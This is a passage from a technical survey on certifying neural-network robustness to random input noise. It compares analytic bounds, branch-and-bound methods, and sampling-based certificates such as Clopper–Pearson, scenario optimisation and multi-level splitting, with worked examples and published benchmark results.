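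How much this affects the published figures depends on which radius was used to set σ. The experiments set σ to at most a third of the worst-case radius, not of the larger radius that PROVEN certifies. With σ at that limit and PROVEN's radius as the box, the effect varies widely between the MNIST networks. For the two-layer arctan network, PROVEN's Gaussian radius is 5.4 times the worst-case one, so the box extends to 16σ, the noise practically never leaves it, and the 99.99% guarantee still holds. For the two-layer ReLU network, the box extends to 4.6σ and the noise leaves it with a probability of up to 0.36%, which lowers the guarantee to about 99.6%. For a residual network (one whose layers also pass their input forward unchanged), the box extends to only 3.2σ. Independent noise then stays inside about a third of the time, and the repaired formula certifies at most 34%.

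## Can splitting the problem into cases make the analytic bound exact?

PROVEN replaces each ReLU with one pair of lines over the whole range of its pre-activation, which causes much of its error. Branch and bound, a standard technique in worst-case verification, splits the problem into cases, called branches, in which the lines fit better. A worst-case verifier needs every branch to pass, but with random noise it only needs to compute how much each branch contributes to the success probability 1 − p.

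Suppose that the branches B₁, …, Bₖ do not overlap and together cover every noisy input. Then, for one rival class,

P(g(X) > 0) = Σ P(g(X) > 0 and X is in Bⱼ).

The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each term and adds them up. If the lower bounds sum to at least 1 − ε, the network meets the tolerance. If the upper bounds sum to less than 1 − ε, it does not. Otherwise the verifier splits one of the branches again and repeats the calculation.

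The running example needs only one cut, on the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where the sum is negative, the ReLU returns 0 and the margin is 1.5, so this branch contributes its full probability of 0.5. Where the sum is zero or more, the margin is 1.5 − (x₁ + x₂), which is positive everywhere except in the failing triangle. This branch contributes 0.5 − 0.03125 = 0.46875. The total is 0.96875, the exact success probability, whereas PROVEN's best calculation gave 0.875. The cut works because it runs along the ReLU's kink, and the ReLU is linear on either side.

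### Cutting the input box

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) cuts the input space into boxes instead. Its algorithm, PV, starts with one box and the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the success probability. It takes the boxes with the highest probability and uses CROWN to bound the margin in each. If the margin cannot be negative anywhere in a box, PV adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If the margin is negative everywhere, PV subtracts that probability from the upper bound. It bisects the remaining boxes along one coordinate and repeats.

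In the running example, suppose PV always cuts an undecided box in half along both axes. Points where the margin is exactly zero have total probability zero, so we can ignore them.

| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Success probability is between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% and 100% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 93.75% and 100% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 95.31% and 98.44% |
| 0.125 | 4 | 96.09% and 97.66% |

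Boxes of side 0.25 are enough to certify a tolerance of 5%. But the edge of the failing triangle is diagonal, and no finite set of boxes can match it exactly, so the interval never shrinks to a single value. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV's bounds converge to the true probability if the margin is zero with probability zero. Under this condition, PV eventually decides every claim unless the success probability equals the threshold. The two are equal in this example at a tolerance of 3.125%, so PV would run forever.

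The probability of a box is easy to compute when the coordinates are independent, because it is the product of the probabilities of its sides. For correlated Gaussian noise, PV feeds independent standard normal variables into the network through an extra linear layer that creates the correlation. The boxes can be infinite. PV cuts an unbounded coordinate at 0, then at 1, 2, 4 and so on, and leaves the outermost boxes undecided until their probability is negligible. This avoids the gap in PROVEN's Gaussian certificates. The paper does not account for floating-point rounding, as a strict proof would need to.

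The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of inputs. If the boundary between success and failure slants across all n coordinates, halving the sides of the boxes halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ⁿ⁻¹. This factor is 2 in the running example and 16 for five inputs.

Published timings fit this estimate fairly well. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks for collision avoidance in drones, each with five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons. Boetius and colleagues bounded the rate at which three of them violate a safety property under uniform inputs. For one network, the interval was 0.17% to 2.92% after ten seconds and 1.12% to 1.75% after an hour. The interval became 4.4 times narrower in 360 times as long, so each halving of its width multiplied the running time by about 16. For the other two networks, the factors were about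 11 and 4. ProVe_SLR, an exact counting tool, took almost nine hours on stronger hardware to compute the first network's exact rate of 1.43%.

PV is fast when the noise affects few inputs. In another ACAS Xu experiment, the noise changed only two of the five inputs, and PV took 21 seconds on average to bound the probability of each output class. An older tool, SpaceScanner, took 33 minutes on better hardware, although the two tests used different reference inputs. On a set of income-prediction problems, PV needed less than 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. The number of neurons affected the running time much less. With four inputs, networks of up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as small ones, though the extra neurons may not have made the decision boundary more complicated.

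Input splitting fails on images for another reason too. PV counts a box only if every point in it passes, so unlike PROVEN, it can't benefit from independent errors cancelling out. Take a network whose margin is a linear function of 784 pixels with equal weights. PROVEN's linear bound is then the margin itself, and the Gaussian formula gives the exact answer without splitting. PV has to find boxes where the margin stays positive under even the worst combination of pixel errors. Halving the range of one pixel reduces the worst possible drop in the margin by 1/784 in one half of the box and not at all in the other.

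### Using samples to place the cuts

Li and colleagues use sampled inputs to choose where to cut the boxes, rather than always cutting them in the middle. This way, large boxes cover the regions far from the boundary, and small boxes are needed only near it. They call the boxes probabilistic hulls because they align them with the axes of the Gaussian noise, which makes their probabilities easy to compute.

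The method repeatedly takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on points drawn in it, half from the noise distribution and half from a uniform distribution. If the points include both successes and failures, the method draws more and tends to discard those whose outputs are far from the boundary. It then fits a regression tree to the rest. Each split in the tree compares one input with a threshold, such as x₃ < 0.2, so each leaf is a box. The method chooses the splits that best separate high outputs from low ones, with a penalty that discourages long, thin boxes. CROWN then checks each leaf.

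An unlucky sample can lead to badly placed cuts but not to a false certificate, because only CROWN's bounds determine whether a box is labeled safe or unsafe. The guarantee is as strong as PV's, apart from rounding error.

On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian noise, the method bounded the success probability to within 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points in 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a tool that enumerates the linear pieces of a ReLU network and discards the improbable ones, gave intervals 4.6 to 12 points wide and took 145 to 747 seconds. Plain branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine. This baseline always cuts the longest side, but Boetius and colleagues found that choosing cuts by the estimated improvement in the bounds works better in practice. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one of the nine test networks, trying 250 combinations.

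On their rocket-landing benchmark, which has nine inputs, the method left intervals 8 to 65 points wide, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. Most of the improvement comes from the tree's cutting rule. When they cut along the longest side instead, the average interval grew from 25 to 92 points on the rocket benchmark and from 3.4 to 6.5 on ACAS Xu. Changing the mixture of uniform and noise samples had a smaller effect. Better cuts save a lot of work, but even an 8-point interval is far too wide for a tolerance of 1%, and the authors say the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

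### Cutting on the sign of a neuron

Boetius and colleagues call splitting on neurons a promising direction because the best worst-case verifiers do it, but they warn that the resulting regions are not boxes and take a lot of computation to integrate over. In *BaB-prob*, Wang and Tsiotras extend neuron splitting to probabilities. A branch is now a list of conditions on pre-activations, such as "neuron 3 of layer 1 is at least 0 and neuron 7 of layer 2 is below 0". A neuron is unstable in a branch if its interval straddles zero and no condition fixes its sign.

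The algorithm works as follows:

1. Compute linear bounds on the margin and on every pre-activation over the region that contains the noise. With no conditions yet, the probability bounds are the same as PROVEN's.
2. Add up the lower and upper bounds of all branches, and stop if the sums decide the claim.
3. Otherwise, take the branch with the largest gap between its two bounds and choose an unstable neuron in it.
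4. Replace the branch with two new ones, which add the conditions z ≥ 0 and z < 0 on that neuron's pre-activation z.
5. Recompute the linear bounds in each new branch, where the chosen ReLU is now exactly linear, and return to step 2.

To bound a branch's contribution, one has to deal with both the margin and the conditions. Deeper pre-activations are not linear in the input, so the algorithm uses their linear bounds too. The lower bound for the branch is the probability that all of the following hold:

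- gᴸ(X) > 0
- zᴸ(X) ≥ 0 for every condition z ≥ 0
- zᵁ(X) < 0 for every condition z < 0

Swapping L and U throughout gives the upper bound. Each bound is the probability that the noisy input satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

This is sound even though the linear bounds hold only inside the branch. First-layer pre-activations are exact linear functions of the input, so an input that passes the first-layer tests satisfies the first-layer conditions. The linear bounds on the second layer are therefore valid for that input, so if it also passes the second-layer tests, it satisfies the second-layer conditions. The same argument applies to each later layer and finally to the margin.

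The method is complete because a ReLU network has finitely many neurons. When a branch has no unstable neurons, the network is linear there, and the branch's lower and upper bounds are equal. In the worst case, the algorithm has to continue until this is true of every branch, and the sum is then exact. Unlike PV, it can then decide a claim whose threshold equals the true probability. The proof covers ReLU networks and extends to other piecewise linear activation functions.

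Splitting into cases takes finitely many steps, but it can be slow because m unstable neurons can produce up to 2ᵐ branches. Many branches are empty because not every combination of signs can occur, but a single layer of 50 neurons can still create about 2.4 million regions in a five-dimensional space. The long running time is expected, since exact counting is #P-complete.

### Which neuron to cut first

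Cutting on the wrong neuron can make the certificate worse. Take a neuron in the second layer with pre-activation y = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5, with the same uniform noise as in the running example. Fast-Lin's lines give

0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5.

These bounds don't determine the sign of y when x₁ + x₂ is between −1 and 1, which happens with probability 75%. If we split on y now, the lower bound for the branch y ≥ 0 counts only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, and the lower bound for the branch y < 0 counts only those with x₁ + x₂ < −1. Each group has probability 12.5%, so the certified success probability can be at most 25%, even for a network that never fails.

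Wang and Tsiotras call that 75% the neuron's uncertainty level, which is the probability that the upper linear bound on the pre-activation is at least 0 while the lower one is negative. The algorithm already has both bounds, so computing the uncertainty level takes much less computation than trying each possible cut. If we cut on x₁ + x₂ first, y becomes linear in each branch and its uncertainty level falls to zero.

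The paper proposes two rules for choosing the neuron. BaB-prob-ordered cuts on an unstable neuron in the earliest layer that has one. That neuron's uncertainty level is always zero, because nothing before it needs approximating, but it may have little influence on the margin. BaB+BaBSR-prob ranks the unstable neurons by a score from worst-case verification, which estimates how much a cut would raise the lower bound on the margin. It then takes the highest-ranked neuron whose uncertainty level is at most 1%.

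### What the experiments found

Wang and Tsiotras compared their two versions with PV and with their own re-implementation of PROVEN, whose code is not public. In each problem, a tool must decide whether a network keeps the correct class ahead of one randomly chosen rival with probability at least 95% under Gaussian noise. The success rate is the share of problems on which a tool reached an answer, yes or no, within 120 seconds. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests used 30 images per network. The table's other rows come from the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools. "MLP-1024-10" is a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, and "Conv-32-4" has four convolutional layers with 32 channels each.

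| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaB+BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP-256-2 | 784 | 70.00% | 33.33% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST MLP-1024-10 | 784 | 6.67% | 6.67% | 56.67% | 20.00% |
| MNIST Conv-32-2 | 784 | 23.33% | 0% | 53.33% | 83.33% |
| CIFAR-10 MLP-1024-10 | 3,072 | 50.00% | 43.33% | 100% | 83.33% |
| CIFAR-10 Conv-32-4 | 3,072 | 3.33% | 0% | 13.33% | 33.33% |
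| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49.00% | 7.00% | 52.00% | 57.00% |
| Text classification (safenlp) | 30 | 35.32% | 41.50% | 99.07% | 99.79% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.22% | 92.47% | 48.39% | 47.85% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.00% | 100% | 95.00% | 81.67% |
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 2–5 | 0% | 91.67% | 100% | 100% |

On images, splitting on neurons works far better than the alternatives. The ordered rule does best on fully connected networks, and the scoring rule does best on convolutional ones, where it needs up to a hundred times fewer splits. PROVEN is still by far the fastest, averaging at most 0.17 seconds. On CIFAR-100, two minutes of splitting adds only 8 percentage points to PROVEN's success rate.

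PV's running times show how little input splitting achieved on images. On MNIST MLP-1024-10, PV settled 2 of the 30 problems, with an average time of 112.01 seconds. The 28 timeouts account for 112 seconds of that average, so the two settled problems together took less than a second. For every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network in the paper, the same calculation shows that PV either settled a problem almost immediately or did not settle it.

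The ranking reverses on ACAS Xu because it has only five inputs. Halving the range of one input narrows the intervals of many neurons, so most neurons may be stable after a few splits, whereas BaB-prob has to fix the signs of up to 300 neurons one at a time. With 784 pixels, halving one pixel's range barely affects any neuron, but splitting on a neuron still removes the approximation error there.

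The number of inputs only partly explains the results. The control tasks have two to five inputs, yet BaB-prob solves all of them and PV solves 91.67%. BaB-prob probably does well on small networks with few unstable neurons, whatever the number of inputs. The settings may also have limited PV, which is designed to process many boxes in parallel but ran with batches of only 4 on the image problems and 8 on most of the competition problems. Larger batches might widen PV's lead on ACAS Xu, but they are very unlikely to make it competitive on images.

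The noise was also very small. For MNIST, 99.7% of it falls within a ball of radius 0.02. If this is an ordinary Euclidean ball and pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel's standard deviation is about 0.0007, roughly a sixth of one grey level. Noise that small will rarely change a trained network's prediction, so the benchmark probably tests mainly how tight the bounds are. It is still unclear how well BaB-prob works when the noise is large enough to make the network misclassify, say, 3% of samples, where a tolerance of 5% leaves little room for error.

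### The certificates rest on sampling

In principle, BaB-prob is an analytic method whose answers are certain, but the reported experiments fall short of this because of the integration problem that Boetius and colleagues pointed out. For Gaussian noise, the linear functions in the branch formula are jointly Gaussian, but when there are more than a few conditions, no simple formula gives the probability that they all hold. Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimated each branch probability from N = 100,000 random samples.

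They compute a confidence level from Bernstein's inequality, which is similar to Hoeffding's but takes the variance into account. Suppose the estimated lower bounds add up to a total that exceeds the required 95% by an amount e. Then the confidence that the true total is at least 95% is given as

1 − exp(−N e² / (2V + 2e/3)), where V = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

and pⱼ is the lower bound for branch j. With a single branch, e has to be about 0.3 percentage points for a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁴. Splitting raises V, because each branch brings its own sampling error, and with very many small branches, the required excess is about 1.3 points.

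If the estimates decide a claim with confidence below 1 − 10⁻⁴, the algorithm continues until it reaches that level or runs out of time. The authors count the problem as solved in either case, but more than 99.5% of the solved problems reached that confidence.

The confidence figure is approximate. The formula needs the true pⱼ, but the authors substitute their estimates. It also assumes that the set of branches and the stopping time are fixed in advance, whereas the algorithm uses the sampled estimates to decide which branch to cut and when to stop. At confidence levels this high, the error is unlikely to change many answers, but the confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁴ is not strictly guaranteed.

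A more basic objection is that sampling takes away the method's main advantage. Anyone who accepts a statistical certificate can run the network itself on 100,000 noisy inputs and test the failure rate directly, without linear bounds or branches. A sampling tool supplied the reference answers for 60 toy problems, and PV and both versions of BaB-prob matched all of them. PROVEN certified 9 of the 49 true claims. Justifying the extra computation of branching would require rigorous bounds on the Gaussian probability of a region defined by many inequalities, so that the certificate is a proof. For now, PV and the method of Li and colleagues come closer to this, but only for networks with few inputs.

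### Analytic methods that do not split

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, choose an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with a known probability and try to prove that the network never fails inside it. If the noise is Gaussian, the ellipsoid's size follows from the chi-squared distribution. For any other noise, Chebyshev's inequality gives a larger ellipsoid from the mean and covariance alone, so the method doesn't require a known distribution or independence.

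The proof uses the fact that y = max(0, x) is equivalent to three conditions: y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy. The method multiplies these conditions by adjustable weights and adds them together, along with the equation of the ellipsoid and further inequalities that link pairs of neurons. A solver then looks for weights that make a certain matrix negative semidefinite, a type of optimisation problem called a semidefinite program. If it finds them, every input in the ellipsoid gives a safe output.

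The solver is one bottleneck because the matrix has a row for every input and every neuron, even with one hidden layer. When Wang and Tsiotras tried the method, it ran out of memory on all the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. It also certified none of the 49 true claims about the toy networks.

The ellipsoid must also contain no failures, and a faster solver would not remove this limitation. In the running example, the noise has variance 1/3 per coordinate, and the failing region begins at a distance of 1.06 from the original input. The largest Chebyshev ellipsoid that avoids this region guarantees a success probability of only 40.7%, even with a perfect analysis of the network. The same problem arises with Gaussian noise in high dimensions. If a flat boundary separates success from failure and the noise is independent on 784 pixels, the boundary needs to be only 1.64 standard deviations away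 for a 95% success probability. An ellipsoid that contains 95% of the noise, however, extends to about 29 standard deviations.

In *Probabilistic Verification of ReLU Neural Networks via Characteristic Functions*, Pilipovsky, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) try to compute the distribution of the network's output directly. The characteristic function of a random variable is the Fourier transform of its distribution. The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of their characteristic functions, which makes the weighted sums in each layer easy to handle. According to Wang and Tsiotras, the method is impractical for deep and wide networks, and it assumes that the neurons within each layer are independent.

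Neurons in the same layer are usually not independent, because they share inputs. Suppose we rewrite the running example with two identical neurons, each with half the weight, so that the margin is 1.5 − 0.5 max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 0.5 max(0, x₁ + x₂). The function is the same, so p is still 3.125%. If we treat the two neurons as independent, both have to be large by coincidence for the network to fail, and the calculated failure probability drops to 0.26%. A user with a tolerance of 1% would then accept a network that fails about three times as often as the tolerance allows.

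## How many random samples does a certificate need?

A certifier can avoid the loose bounds and long running times of the analytic methods by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on N independent noisy inputs and counts how many change the prediction. The required N depends only on the tolerance ε and the chance of error δ.

### When every sample passes

Suppose the network does not meet the tolerance, so p is greater than ε. Each draw then passes with probability below 1 − ε, and all N draws pass with probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. A certifier that issues a certificate only when every draw passes is therefore statistically sound if

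(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

For small ε, this is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. The table gives the smallest N and, for comparison, the number of draws that Hoeffding's inequality requires when none fails.

| Tolerance ε | N for δ = 10⁻⁴ | N for δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | N from Hoeffding, δ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 | 449 | 1,843 |
| 1% | 917 | 2,292 | 46,052 |
| 0.1% | 9,206 | 23,015 | 4,605,171 |
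| 0.01% | 92,099 | 230,247 | 460,517,019 |

Making the error chance a million times smaller takes only 2.5 times as many samples, but making the tolerance ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

The formula doesn't include the input dimension or the network size because each draw either passes or fails, and the probability of any given number of failures depends only on p and N. A larger network does take longer to run. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran a DenseNet image classifier with about two million parameters on 5 million noisy images in about an hour. At that speed, the 92,099 runs needed for a tolerance of 0.01% would take a little over a minute.

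The zero-failure rule often rejects networks that do meet the tolerance. In the running example p is 3.125%, so the network meets a 5% tolerance, but all 180 draws pass only 0.33% of the time. To pass with 90% probability, a network needs a p of about 0.06%, roughly 1/85 of the tolerance.

### When some samples fail

A certifier that allows some failures can use the Clopper–Pearson limit. If k of the N draws fail, the limit is the value p_U that solves

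Σ C(N, i) p_Uⁱ (1 − p_U)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i = 0, …, k.

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures when the failure probability is p_U. If the true p were larger than p_U, the probability of seeing so few failures would be below δ. So p ≤ p_U with confidence 1 − δ, and the certifier can issue a certificate if p_U is at most ε. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − p_U)ᴺ = δ, which is the zero-failure rule.

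Suppose 31 of 1,000 draws fail in the running example, about as many as we'd expect. At δ = 1%, the limit is 4.62%, so the test certifies the 5% tolerance. At δ = 10⁻⁴, the limit is 5.67%, so the test doesn't. 62 failures in 2,000 draws is the same observed rate, but the test then certifies 5% even at δ = 10⁻⁴.

As with Hoeffding's inequality, the certifier has to fix N in advance. If it draws another 1,000 samples after a failed test and tests again, it has a second opportunity to issue a false certificate, so the probability of error can rise to 2δ. The certifier can plan for two tests by allowing each an error probability of δ/2, but stopping at an arbitrary time requires different inequalities.

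### Why Hoeffding's inequality wastes samples

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of k/N + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)). For 31 failures in 1,000 draws, that is 7.9% at δ = 1% and 9.9% at δ = 10⁻⁴. Even if no draw fails, the limit falls to ε only when N reaches ln(1/δ) / (2ε²), so the required number of draws grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Hoeffding's inequality can greatly overestimate the number of samples needed because it uses only the range of each variable. A draw that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Hoeffding's exponent, 2Nu², matches the normal approximation for variance 1/4, so the inequality in effect treats every draw as a fair coin flip. At p = 1%, the true variance is about 25 times smaller. When failures are rare, the observed rate fluctuates by about √(p/N), so N needs to grow only as 1/p to keep the fluctuation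 at a fixed fraction of p.

Bernstein's inequality avoids most of the extra draws that Hoeffding's requires, because it takes the variance into account. With ε = 1%, δ = 10⁻⁴ and no failures, it needs 2,438 draws, compared with 46,052 for Hoeffding and 917 for the exact rule. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses the smaller of a Hoeffding term and a Bernstein term in its certificates for margins. Neither inequality is necessary for a plain failure count, because the count has a binomial distribution and the Clopper–Pearson limit uses that distribution exactly.

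### Using the sampled margins

A failure count does not show how easily each draw passes. In *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise*, Anderson and Sojoudi use the sampled outputs to certify a value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. If the value is positive, the network meets the tolerance for that rival.

The assumptions are weak. The network can be almost any function. The certifier must be able to draw independent samples from the noise distribution, but it doesn't need a formula for it. The noise can be unbounded or correlated across coordinates.

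The method searches for a set that contains all the sampled outputs and lies as far as possible on the safe side. This is an instance of scenario optimisation, a technique that replaces a requirement on a probability with the same requirement on every sample. If d parameters describe the set and the search is a convex optimisation problem, it is enough to draw

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d)

samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set then contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε. In one experiment, a neural network controls a system of ten linked nodes while links drop out at random with probability 20%. The outputs are two-dimensional and the set is a disc, so d is 3, and 581 simulations are enough for ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁵. PROVEN's formulas for independent or Gaussian input noise don't directly cover noise of this kind.

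If the set is a half-space, the answer is the smallest sampled margin. Let m be the largest value that the margin reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The smallest sampled margin can be greater than m only if all N draws land above m, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵, the zero-failure count of 11,508 samples is therefore enough, although the paper's formula with d = 1 requires 25,026. The certifier gets a guaranteed margin from the same samples it would use to count failures.

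For several rivals, the paper splits ε and δ equally among them and draws separate samples for each. With nine rivals and the same overall ε and δ, that takes about 2.4 million draws. A footnote in the paper also permits recording the smallest of the nine margins for each draw and treating it as a single margin. This brings the count back to 11,508 and removes the need for the union bound that weakened PROVEN's guarantees.

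Anderson and Sojoudi compared the smallest sampled margin with PROVEN on the MNIST networks from the PROVEN paper, using uniform noise, ε = 0.1% and δ = 10⁻⁵. Each figure is an average over ten images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image.

| Network | Noise radius | PROVEN's bound on the margin | Smallest sampled margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×[20] | 0.01 | 24.51 | 14.11 |
| 2×[20] | 0.05 | −1.33 | 12.34 |
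| 2×[20] | 0.1 | −42.09 | 10.25 |
| 2×[20] | 0.5 | −404.42 | −7.21 |
| 3×[1024] | 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| 3×[1024] | 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| 3×[1024] | 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| 3×[1024] | 0.5 | −6872.3 | 6.89 |

At a radius of 0.1, sampling still certifies every image on both networks. The exact worst-case radius for the 2×[20] network averages about 0.07, so sampling certifies a larger radius than that average, which PROVEN did not. On the 3×[1024] network, sampling certifies 80% of the images even at 0.5, half a pixel's full range. The 25,026 runs took about two seconds on a laptop, roughly as long as PROVEN's calculation.

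The rows for a radius of 0.01 look wrong. The paper concludes that PROVEN is tighter there, but both columns are supposed to be lower limits on the same quantity. If PROVEN's bound for ε = 25% on the 2×[20] network were correct, at least three quarters of the margins would be 24.88 or more. Yet the smallest margin averages 14.28 in samples of 101 and 14.11 in samples of 25,026, so the margins are almost certainly clustered just above 14. The two methods may have used different rival classes. The discrepancy hardly affects the comparison at larger radii, where PROVEN's bounds are in the negative hundreds or thousands.

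Those failures come from the linear bounds. On 100 random linear classifiers, where the linear bounds are exact, the two methods nearly agree. At a radius of 0.05, the average margin is 1.71 for PROVEN and 1.79 for sampling. Anderson and Sojoudi also propose replacing the later layers with linear bounds to speed up each run. This cut the sampling time by nearly a factor of 100 in deep networks, with little loss in the certified margin. But the test networks had random weights and only ten inputs, and on trained networks the linear bounds could make the certificate loose again, as they do in PROVEN.

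The paper also compares its method with a 2004 rule by Zakrzewski, which assumes before sampling that all values of p are equally likely and needs ln(1/δ)/ε − 1 passing samples. That assumption saves about one sample compared with the zero-failure rule, which makes no assumption about p.

### A toolbox and its missing correction

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python toolbox with two sampling methods. The user specifies a set of acceptable outputs, and the toolbox computes each sampled output's signed distance from the set, which is negative inside the set and positive outside. If too few outputs land inside, the toolbox calculates how far the set must expand to include enough of them.

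The first method uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which bounds the error in the whole estimated distribution of distances at once. For an error of at most u, it needs ln(2/δ) / (2u²) samples, the same 1/u² growth as Hoeffding. The second method uses the largest sampled distance and a scenario formula,

N ≥ (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/δ) + 1).

When u, ε and δ are all 0.1%, the first method needs 3,800,452 samples and the second needs 12,510. The zero-failure rule needs 6,905 and supports the same conclusion, by the argument for the smallest margin.

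When SAVER resizes a set with the DKW method, it picks the distance at which the estimated probability equals the required one. This ignores the estimation error, so the guaranteed probability is lower than the stated one by u. This matters most in the paper's aircraft example, where a neural network estimates a taxiing plane's position from camera images with Gaussian noise on every pixel. The plane should end up within 1 metre of the centreline with a probability of at least 90%. After 381 simulations, which took two hours, SAVER found that the plane did not meet this requirement and used the DKW method to widen the limit to 1.9 metres. But u was 10%, so the DKW inequality guarantees a probability of only 80% at that distance. The scenario method widened the limit to 2.25 metres, and its 90% guarantee holds.

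A bound based on the largest sample can also be loose when the noise has heavy tails. In another example, the inputs follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The DKW method shrank the disc of acceptable outputs to a radius of 767, while the scenario method stopped at 16,221. Most of that gap arises because a single extreme draw can lie far from the rest. A binomial calculation shows that with 12,510 samples, the certifier could have discarded the two most extreme outputs and still had a valid certificate for the same ε and δ.

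For images, the toolbox defines the acceptable set as all score vectors in which the correct class has the highest score. In its test on a handwritten 7 with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25 on each pixel, the network did not reach 99% success.

### Failures too rare for plain sampling

Plain sampling becomes impractical when the tolerated failure probability is tiny. Estimating a failure probability near 10⁻ʳ to within about 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² samples, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on the reliability of engineering models. A probability near 10⁻⁸ would therefore take ten billion samples.

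Multi-level splitting, which Webb and colleagues adapted to neural networks, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with, say, 10,000 noisy inputs and computes the smallest margin of each. It then sets a level so that a tenth of the inputs have margins below it, keeps those inputs, and copies them at random until there are 10,000 again. Each copy then takes many small random steps. With uniform noise, the algorithm rejects any step that leaves the box or raises the margin above the level. After enough steps, the copies spread out over the region below the level. The algorithm then sets a lower level and repeats the process until the level reaches zero. The estimate of p is the product of the fractions kept at each stage.

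In the running example, a tenth of the margins are below 0.394. Of the inputs in that region, 31.25% fail, so p is 0.1 × 0.3125, or 3.125%. A failure probability of 10⁻⁸ takes about eight levels. If no failures exist, the levels never reach zero, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once its running estimate falls below a threshold chosen by the user.

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Splitting found violations of exactly those 172, typically in about 3 seconds per property. Plain sampling with ten billion inputs took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the rarest violations.

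On the larger DenseNet, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling at noise radii where failures were common enough to compare the two. Unlike plain sampling, splitting is sensitive to the input dimension. It needed more random steps per level on the CIFAR-10 network than on the MNIST one to reach similar accuracy, and it also needed more steps for rarer failures.

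### An estimate or a certificate?

Any failing input that splitting finds proves that the network can fail. If it finds none, Webb and colleagues say that the result is only a statistical estimate. That estimate has no error chance δ, so it is not a certificate in the sense used here. In one experiment, they set the threshold at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small to check by plain sampling.

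Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turn splitting into a test with a stated error probability. They keep a small number K of samples and at each step replace only the one with the largest margin, drawing its replacement from the noise distribution restricted to inputs with smaller margins. If these draws are exact, the number of replacements before all K samples fail follows a Poisson distribution with mean K ln(1/p). The test certifies p ≤ ε if some sample still passes after m replacements, where m is large enough that this would happen with probability at most δ if p were equal to ε.

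With two samples, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.1%, the mean is 46 and m is 69. Each replacement takes about 50 runs of the network, so the test needs at most about 3,500 runs. The zero-failure rule would need 69 billion. The number of runs the test needs grows with ln(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

In practice, the replacement is only an approximate draw, made by copying a surviving sample and moving it about 50 random steps. Tit and colleagues prove that the test approaches its stated error chance exponentially fast as the number of steps grows, but this doesn't tell the user how close it is after 50. The approximation can also lead to a false certificate. Suppose the margin has a wide dip that stays above zero and a narrow dip elsewhere that goes below it. If both samples settle in the wide dip and can't step across to the narrow one, the test uses up its 69 replacements and certifies a network that may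 fail more often than ε.

Plain sampling doesn't have this problem, because its draws are independent. If none of ten billion draws fails, p is at most 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ with δ = 10⁻⁴, no matter how the margin behaves between the sampled points. Splitting can reach much smaller probabilities with far fewer runs, but its guarantee depends on how well the random steps explore the region.

Later work mostly tries to make the search more efficient. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) uses the network's gradients, which black-box methods don't use. In engineering, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling, which draws from a distribution that produces more failures and reweights the results to correct for this. It warns that too few samples per level can make the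 estimate badly wrong. Webb and colleagues had avoided importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension.

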